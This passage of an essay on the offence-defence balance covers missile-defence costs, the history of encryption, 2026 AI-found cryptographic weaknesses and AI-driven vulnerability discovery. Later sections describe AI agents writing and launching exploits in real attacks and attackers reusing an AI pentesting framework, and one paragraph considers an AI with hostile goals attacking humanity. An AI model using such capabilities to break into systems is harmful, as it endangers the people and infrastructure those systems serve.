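The attacker has better options than building more missiles. One is to shorten the time they burn. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5% heavier. With that burn time, the formula for Hami raises the number of satellites to about 130,000 and the initial cost to roughly $560 billion. The attacker could also shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Lair and colleagues cite, gave small ground-launched weapons a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Real anti-satellite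 weapons are probably more expensive than the study assumed, but at a ratio anywhere near 40 to 1, the satellites would fail Nitze's tests of both survivability and cost.

Russia's new Sarmat missile is an easier target because it uses liquid fuel and probably burns for longer. Lair and colleagues estimate that about 2,600 satellites could engage 34 Sarmats for $11.4 billion, which is still about $335 million per missile. Most of the warheads would still escape, because the estimate allows interceptors to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop.

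Supporters of SDI had an answer to such calculations. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that costs change with technology, and they have. Lewis told Scientific American that the decisive argument against orbital interceptors in the 1980s was the impossibility of launching thousands of satellites, and SpaceX has since put more than 10,000 into orbit for Starlink. Cheap launch makes the system possible to build, but it would still cost more than the attack. Even if launches were free, the defender would need over $300 million worth of interceptors for each missile at Hami.

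### Short-range missiles and drones

Defences against slower weapons have done better. Israel's Iron Dome was built to stop home-made rockets that travel at about 1 kilometre per second and carry the equivalent of about 10 kilograms of TNT. The American Physical Society reports claims that it disables 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages, but only 40% to 45% of all those fired at the area it defends. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies seem to have intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest.

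The defenders succeeded partly because light decoys don't work inside the atmosphere. They also didn't need to stop every warhead. About ten Iranian warheads hit their targets and did minimal damage, mostly because the targets were air bases, which are hard to destroy. If ten nuclear missiles had been heading for cities and the defenders had stopped each with 80% probability, they would have had only an 11% chance of stopping them all.

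Cheap drones can make even a successful defence expensive. Russia has attacked Ukraine with long-range drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars, while one interceptor for the American Patriot system costs several million. Ukraine has repeatedly run short of Patriot interceptors, which it also needs against ballistic missiles. Defenders can narrow the cost gap with guns, jamming or small interceptor drones, so the Patriot's price doesn't show that every defence against drones must lose. Fighter aircraft shot down many of the slow drones that Iran launched in 2024.

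The cost of protecting many sites is harder to reduce. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on costs, estimates in *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that protecting 100 sites against small drones would cost about $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year to operate. Each further site adds about $74 million because equipment at one site can't protect another, while an attacker can take the same few drones to any unprotected site.

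### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China. The aims have since narrowed. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority is defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders. A first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems, and a second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as beam weapons.

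Guetlein expects the programme to cost $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do what Trump's order described would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with about 60% going to interceptors in space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the 7,800 orbital interceptors in CBO's design could engage only ten targets at once. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein told lawmakers outside groups simply scale up the cost of older systems. Much of the gap may exist because the two estimates cover different systems and periods, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its own design.

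Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests for orbital interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027, but funding is less certain. In September, the Senate's majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide the extra $18 billion that Trump had requested. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* had already reported Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without additional funds.

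Even the narrower aim is demanding. Lamb and Grego note that a limited Russian or Chinese strike might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, and they don't expect the existing ground-based system to be reliable against more than a few missiles with simple decoys for the next 15 years. In *Golden Dome*, Clark, who supports missile defence, fairly asks what its cost-effectiveness should be compared with. The present alternative is to threaten massive nuclear retaliation. A country might reasonably overpay for protection against a small accidental launch, since nobody would be adding missiles to overwhelm it, but overpaying for defence against a rival that can respond only leads to a larger arms race.

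### Whether the balance ever shifts for long

One could reply that missile defence is an unusual case. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little historical evidence that new technology changes the overall balance much, even during technological revolutions. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that this is because defenders can afford to spend more against a new weapon when it threatens more. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any protection that worked and cost less than $10 billion.

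This is a good reason not to judge a weapon by the first damage it could do, but it holds only if effective, affordable protection exists. Cities are worth far more than aircraft carriers, yet seventy years of spending have not produced a reliable shield against ICBMs. Governments have relied on the threat of retaliation instead.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon counts nuclear weapons as favouring defence. That makes sense if the balance measures how easily one state can conquer another, since few would risk invading a nuclear power, but less sense if it measures how easily someone can kill the people who live there. The balance between states can therefore seem stable even as everyone becomes much more vulnerable.

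The historical record also consists almost entirely of attackers who wanted a habitable world afterwards. Conquerors want land and people to rule, and they have homes to lose. A cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, or an AI that doesn't need food or breathable air, may not care whether the world stays habitable. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees with Tabarrok that the offence-defence balance is central to whether humanity could defend itself against an AI with hostile goals. Such an attacker would first have to get hold of the weapons. History is a much better guide to that step than to what would happen next, because people have long experience of guarding stockpiles and command systems.

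### Faster decisions and a single operator

Stronger AI could help missile defenders by shortening the time they need to react. In the Hami example, cutting that time from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the number of satellites needed from about 33,000 to 23,000. But the gain is limited. Even if a computer fired the interceptors at the instant of launch, stopping missiles with a 100-second burn would require about 67,000 satellites. AI might also get better at telling warheads from decoys, but it can work only with what the sensors detect, and attackers could use AI to design better disguises. Stronger AI therefore seems unlikely to give defenders a lasting advantage against ICBMs. It may matter more for drones, which far more groups can afford.

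A working shield would still be a poor fit for d/acc. A small country couldn't buy just its own share of an orbital defence, because the satellites protecting it at one moment would be over an ocean a few minutes later. It would have to pay for nearly the whole constellation or depend on somebody else's. Lair and colleagues point out that a 15-second reaction time leaves almost no time for a human decision, and that the system might fire on a peaceful space launch by mistake. Its owner could also fire on launches deliberately, and so decide which other countries could reach space.

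## Encryption: a defensive technology that succeeded

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike missile defence, it costs almost nothing, and anyone with a phone can use it without waiting for a government to deploy it. Even critics of d/acc usually concede that defenders have the advantage in cryptography. In 2026, however, AI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that people use every day.

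### Why defence is so cheap

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Without a shortcut, an attacker has to try keys until one works, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

Users hardly notice the extra computation that a longer key requires. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and in fourteen with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the user about 40% more work but multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128. In missile defence, the attacker has the advantage, because adding to the attack is far cheaper than adding to the defence.

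Encryption with short keys can be broken. DES, the American standard from 1977, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. But defenders could respond cheaply by switching to a new cipher with longer keys.

AES requires both people to have the same key, and strangers on the internet have no safe way to hand one over. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each person a key to publish and another to keep secret. In RSA, the secret is a pair of large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, as far as anyone knows. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies instead on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself. Browsers and messaging apps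 typically use a public-key system to agree on a key, then encrypt the message with a cipher such as AES. Public-key signatures also prove who sent a payment or wrote a software update.

Mathematicians haven't proved that these problems are hard, but people trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcuts either, but public-key systems need more mathematical structure, which gives an attacker more to exploit. When Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed elliptic curves in the 1980s, one attraction was that the fast attacks on older systems didn't seem to work on them. If someone finds a faster method, every key of the usual length may become too short at once.

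### How encryption spread

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious cryptography in secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and RSA followed a year later. Mathematicians working for British intelligence had made much the same discoveries a few years earlier, but the government kept their work secret until 1997, so the public gained nothing from it.

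In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, free software for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules were looser for printed books than for software.

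Companies could usually export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A computer making 10^18 guesses a second could try every such key in about a millionth of a second. Even in 1995, a French researcher needed only eight days to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser, using the idle time of office and university computers.

The US government also tried to preserve its access to encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of a spare key. Officials with a warrant could combine the halves and listen. A year later the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the scheme. The chip relied on a 16-bit checksum to confirm that a caller had sent the information officials would need, and a user could try about 65,000 possibilities to find a false value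 that passed. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

The export rules lasted longer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the rules violated his freedom of speech. American companies were also complaining that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before the case was over. But some of the damage remained, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites would still accept the short RSA keys of the export era, which anyone could break with about $100 of rented computing.

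Most web traffic still travelled unencrypted for years afterwards, partly because website owners had to buy and install a certificate proving who they were. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began giving certificates away automatically in 2015. It reported that browsers loaded 58% of pages over encrypted connections in June 2017 and 81% in early 2020. By then it served nearly 192 million websites on a budget of about $3.35 million a year. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, so that even the company could not read their messages.

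Encryption still depends partly on central organisations. Browser makers decide whose certificates to trust, and WhatsApp's owner can change the app. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, chooses many of the standards that the rest of the world follows. It once standardised a random-number generator designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking service. In 2007 two outside researchers showed that the designer could have kept a secret way to predict the generator's output, and NIST withdrew it in 2014. Even so, none of these organisations has to act each time someone needs protection, and outsiders can check much of what they do. Encryption therefore comes about as close as any widely used technology to what Buterin wants.

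### What encryption does not protect

Encryption protects a message on its way between devices. If spyware is running on the recipient's phone, the attacker can read the message when the recipient does. Encryption also usually leaves metadata visible, such as who contacted whom and when. And it doesn't help someone who gives a password to a fraudster, whose connection may be encrypted too. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

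The same computational advantage can also serve an attacker. Ransomware criminals encrypt a hospital's files and sell it the key, which the hospital can't guess any more than a spy could. Police also can't break a good cipher to read a criminal's messages. Encryption favours whoever wants to withhold information, usually but not always the defender.

### What AI found in 2026

The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that the record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits using its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits using Claude. This advance came more from engineering than from mathematics, as the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics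 processors and used idle machines.

Neither record threatens RSA keys of the lengths that experts now recommend. The work needed by the best published method grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, while a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. So it is plausible that, as Weis said, many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors can now break 1,024-bit keys. But careful users gave those up years ago.

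AI had already produced new mathematics in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Claude also sped up an attack on a version of AES that has seven rounds instead of ten and that nobody uses to protect data.

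On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography people use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

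Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are weak. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to look for several methods, including all elliptic curves except two long ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He maintains a widely used cryptography library, so his inference deserves some weight. But Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving another off its list doesn't mean that it is insecure. The security expert Bruce Schneier has said that a reliable source told him a 256-bit curve was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

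How badly these curves are broken matters a great deal. Cryptographers had believed that attacking an n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) steps. *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Cook, 2026) reports a rumour that the true figure is closer to 2^(n/3). For a 256-bit curve, that would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^85. At 10^18 steps a second, the attack would take about eighteen months instead of ten trillion years. Each step takes far more computing than one guess at an AES key, so the attack would still be a huge undertaking, but a rich government might think it worthwhile for a few valuable keys.

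Even then, lengthening the keys would add far less work for users than for attackers. A 384-bit curve would restore the original 128 bits of security, since 384 ÷ 3 = 128. The user's calculations grow roughly with the cube of the curve's length, so they would take about three and a half times as long, while the attacker's work would grow by a factor of seven trillion. Defenders would lose this advantage only if someone found a much faster kind of attack, in which the work barely grew as keys got longer.

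### Replacements that already existed

Cryptographers had been preparing for such an attack, though they expected it to come from a quantum computer. A large enough one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST therefore published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments set deadlines running to 2035 for switching to them (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

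Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings do not affect these standards, and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards after assessing research Anthropic had reported. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in backing a faster switch.

The move was already well under way for web browsing. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that most of the human traffic it carried used post-quantum key agreement. Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which gives defenders the independent layers they hope for, since an attacker has to break both.

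The switch to post-quantum signatures is further behind. Most websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic curves, and an attacker who could forge those signatures could impersonate a bank or send out malicious software updates. The replacements are also larger. An elliptic-curve signature typically takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Browsers can handle the extra size fairly easily, but it is a bigger problem for a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every transaction.

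### Two ways to read the findings

Critics of d/acc could reasonably count this in their favour. The models were general-purpose, as the critics predicted, and within months they had found weaknesses that decades of expert scrutiny had missed, or at least not made public. If Valsorda is right, one of those weaknesses is in curves that *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) lists as longstanding defaults in Chrome, Signal and WhatsApp.

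New standards can't protect messages that have already been sent, either. Intelligence services can record encrypted traffic today and read it once they find a way to decrypt it, so anything sent using only a weakened curve stays exposed.

However, defenders learned of the weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them, and they had replacements ready. There is still no known practical attack on AES. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

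The timing was also lucky. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is in the middle of choosing new ones. HAWK is an example, since it might have been in millions of devices if its flaw had been found ten years later. People also have better reason to trust a code after an AI has searched hard for weaknesses in it and found none. Machine-checked proofs can help confirm that software carries out an algorithm correctly.

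Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all of the hard problems. In one version of this, which theorists call Minicrypt, ordinary ciphers and signatures still work but public-key encryption is impossible. Two strangers would then need to share a secret before they could talk privately. Most would probably get it from a phone company, bank or government, which could also read what they said. Encryption would therefore lose much of what makes it attractive to d/acc.

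There is no sign yet that we live in Minicrypt. Anthropic published results on lattices on 30 November, and outside cryptographers judged them interesting but no threat to anything in use. Valsorda finds them reassuring, since they suggest that the AI companies have been attacking the new standards and this is the best they have found. But researchers have studied the lattice problems behind ML-KEM for less time than factoring. Buterin warned in October that AI might find weaknesses in lattice-based systems too (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). He thinks complete breaks are unlikely (EconoTimes, *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*), but expects some systems to need longer keys, which would reduce their performance.

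The present evidence favors the optimistic reading of the mathematics, since defenders have lost some of their security margin but can easily restore it. The pessimistic reading is stronger for the transition, because a model can find a flaw in days, while replacing an algorithm worldwide takes years. If everyone had received the same AI on the same day, attackers would have had those years to exploit the flaws they found. Giving everyone stronger AI would therefore probably narrow the defenders' advantage at first, but might widen it again once defenders had moved to systems that AI had tried and failed to break.

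### A head start for a few

Defenders learned first because two companies had the strongest models, kept them private and chose to report what they found. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that discoveries like these could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. An equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would have given criminals and foreign intelligence services the same chance to make these discoveries.

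It isn't clear that the lead is long enough. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Mowshowitz guesses in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) that it will take about 12 months before open-weight Chinese models could make similar discoveries. Anthropic has reportedly held back such research since October, so it had probably made its discoveries by then. A 90-day lead would run out months before the companies finish moving even their own systems. Twelve months would be enough for them, but not for the slower organisations that had planned for 2035.

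Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do this kind of sensitive work, and a first look for itself at any significant findings. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

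Control may be more practical now than it was in the 1990s. Back then the government had to stop anyone with a computer from copying a program, while today it can achieve much of the control it wants by talking to three companies. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian still expects control to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. He told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks the government is best placed to decide how this work proceeds. But he accepts that a pause gains at most a year or two, and that defenders won't know during that time what is about to break. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

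The secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST hasn't said which algorithms are affected, and that the experts who know have, as he understands it, sworn not to talk. Everyone else must choose between upgrading everything in a hurry, which can take important systems down, and waiting for better information. Naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look, but the NSA's guidance has already led Valsorda and others to suspect 256-bit curves. Foreign intelligence services can read that guidance too, so silence may now be hurting small defenders more than capable attackers. The secrecy also resembles what Buterin complained of at OpenAI in 2023.

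People also distrust the NSA because its job includes breaking codes. Wang suspects that the agency has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015, when it stopped recommending one of them for secret information. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, had examined earlier theories about the NSA's puzzling announcement that year. Wang's claim is speculation, and Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026). If Wang is right, though, AI has helped the public by exposing a flaw that one government was exploiting in secret.

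### Upgrading without an operator

Encryption usually works without a central operator, but replacing it is easier with one. Google can send a new version of Chrome to billions of devices. Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had sped up their moves to post-quantum cryptography. Bitcoin, which protects its owners' money with signatures on a 256-bit curve, has no central operator. Its developers and users would have to agree on a replacement, and then each owner would have to move their own coins, which people who have died or lost their keys cannot do.

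Ethereum, Buterin's own network, has the same difficulty. According to *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026), the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, has declared an elliptic curve called BN254 insecure and told users of Tornado Cash, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency came from, to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change its core code in 2020 so that no government could force them to, which means they can't repair it either. Buterin said the cryptography used by Ethereum's validators, the computers that keep its records, is no longer comfortably safe. Ethereum now plans to rely more on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse and have less mathematical structure for an AI to exploit.

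## Software flaws: the same AI finds them for attackers and defenders

Attackers rarely need to break encryption, because the software around it usually contains mistakes. If a programmer forgets to check the length of incoming messages, for example, an attacker may be able to take over any computer that receives an overlong one. Finding such a mistake takes much the same skills whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Attackers and defenders can therefore use the same general-purpose AI for nearly the same job, which makes software the most direct test of the practicality objection.

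### From flaw to repair

Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner hasn't allowed. A defender has to write a patch, which corrects the faulty code, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. A flaw that the developers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

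By convention, researchers who find a flaw tell the developers privately and publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. This gives users time to update. But attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so anyone who hasn't installed the patch may be in more danger after its release than before.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of WannaCry, an attack that hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and caused more than $4 billion in losses. It used a flaw in Windows that the NSA had known about for years before Microsoft did. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but the victims had not installed it.

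### When more effort helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into looking for flaws. In their model, a system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Attackers who spend A units therefore find A flaws, defenders who spend D units find D, and neither can find more than N. Defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number of zero-days that attackers end up with is

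S = A × (N − D) ÷ N

where (N − D) ÷ N is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. Better AI has the same effect as more effort, since it lets both groups find more flaws for the same money.

Suppose there are 10 flaws and both groups work equally hard. If each group finds only one, they will probably find different ones, so attackers can usually still use theirs. As effort grows, attackers do better until each group finds half the flaws. After that, they do worse because defenders have already fixed most of what they find. The middle column of this table gives the model's results, and the last column shows what happens if people install only 70% of the patches.

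| Flaws each group finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs every patch | Usable flaws if people install 70% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

The formula also shows when extra spending on defence achieves more than extra spending on attack. One more unit of attack adds (N − D) ÷ N zero-days, and one more unit of defence removes A ÷ N. If a unit costs the same for everyone, defence achieves more once A + D is greater than N. When each group has found three flaws out of ten, another unit of attack adds 0.7 of a zero-day and another unit of defence removes 0.3. When each has found eight, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8.

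Missile defence doesn't have this turning point. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect attackers to keep their advantage as both countries build more missiles, because defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors. But a program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders can hope to find nearly all of them.

This depends on several assumptions. Flaws have to run out, so defenders must remove them faster than new code adds them. That isn't guaranteed, because AI also helps people write much more code. People also have to install the patches. The last column shows that if they don't, attackers keep much of their advantage however many flaws defenders find. Finally, the model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. This is probably too pessimistic, because two people who use the same AI are likely to find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours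 defenders.

Defenders can find most of a system's flaws and still be in danger. If attackers and defenders each find nine of ten flaws, attackers have a 90% chance of having found the one that defenders missed. If each group finds 99% of the flaws in a system with 1,000, about ten zero-days remain. Defenders of a large system therefore have to find almost every flaw, unless attackers need several at once. Attackers often do, because browsers and operating systems isolate their parts from one another.

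### What AI has found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether AI could do the defender's work without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs to score the results. Between them, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the average cost was about $152 per task. No single system did as well as all seven together, and planted flaws may differ from natural ones. But the teams released their systems as open source, so small developers could use them too, as d/acc's supporters would want.

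In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable bug-finder. It did not release the model to the public because it didn't think any company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. Anthropic put copies of the model on machines cut off from the internet, gave them a program's source code, and asked each copy to look for flaws in a different file. Another copy then checked the reports. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos found a flaw that everyone had missed for 27 years, along with several dozen lesser problems. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

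Mythos was also good at attack. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

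Nobody had trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues say its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. This strongly supports the critics' first two premises, that the most powerful tools will be general-purpose and that such tools help attackers as readily as defenders, but it doesn't settle which side will gain more.

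Defenders gained first because Anthropic gave them the model early. By 22 May, about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates directly to its users, so it could fix flaws soon after finding them.

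### The queue for repairs

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the code's maintainers, who had patched 75.

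Some of the delay was normal, since most of the reports were less than 90 days old. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer fixing 30 of them one at a time would need more than a year.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records about five months after the project began. The total had grown to 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached maintainers, and the main ledger listed just 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, still less than 2% of the total. Claude had also overstated the danger, rating 91.5% of the flaws in the comparison as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but he used Anthropic's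 published figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

The percentage is low partly because Anthropic has not yet separated false alarms and minor bugs from the rest. The backlog is still dangerous, because anyone who stole Anthropic's list of thousands of probable, unrepaired flaws would get much of the benefit of Mythos without needing the model.

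Flaws can be fixed faster when the people who find them also own the code. Anthropic reported that business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers didn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a stranger's report. This suggests AI can relieve part of the bottleneck, but someone still has to check that a patch works and persuade everyone else to install it.

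### Who got the head start

Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation were among the first to receive Mythos, according to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities, Launches Project Glasswing*. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. It also promised $100 million in credits so that participants could use the model for free.

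There is a good case for choosing these partners. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects hundreds of millions of people. Few organisations had access to Mythos, but anyone could install the patches. But the arrangement made one company responsible for deciding whose software to protect first. A small firm with its own specialised software, or a country with few well-known technology companies, had to wait.

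Defenders' head start was also limited. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos. If most of the flaws Anthropic found had still not reached maintainers months later, defenders had used only part of their time well.

### Attackers are using AI too

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. In November, Google's security researchers described an AI system that wrote and launched exploits in real attacks without human input. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that the system exploited flaws that already had patches, so its victims were people who had not installed them. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire,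 2026) reports that Google has seen both criminals and advanced hacking groups, which often work for governments, increasingly use AI.

Attackers can also reuse tools built for defence. Cairn is an open-source program that directs AI agents in penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers using it against a medical imaging application. After a day of failed attempts to break in, the agents exploited a zero-day vulnerability.

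Removing such a tool after its release may achieve little. Researchers found 8,427 internet-connected control panels for ARTEX, an AI hacking program, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the program was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). People could clearly still get the software, though a control panel isn't proof of an attack and some may belong to researchers.

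In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Five cases are too few to estimate how often such attacks work, especially as victims are less likely to notice failed ones. But they show that AI agents can break into important systems outside the laboratory.

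### Organisations that patch slowly

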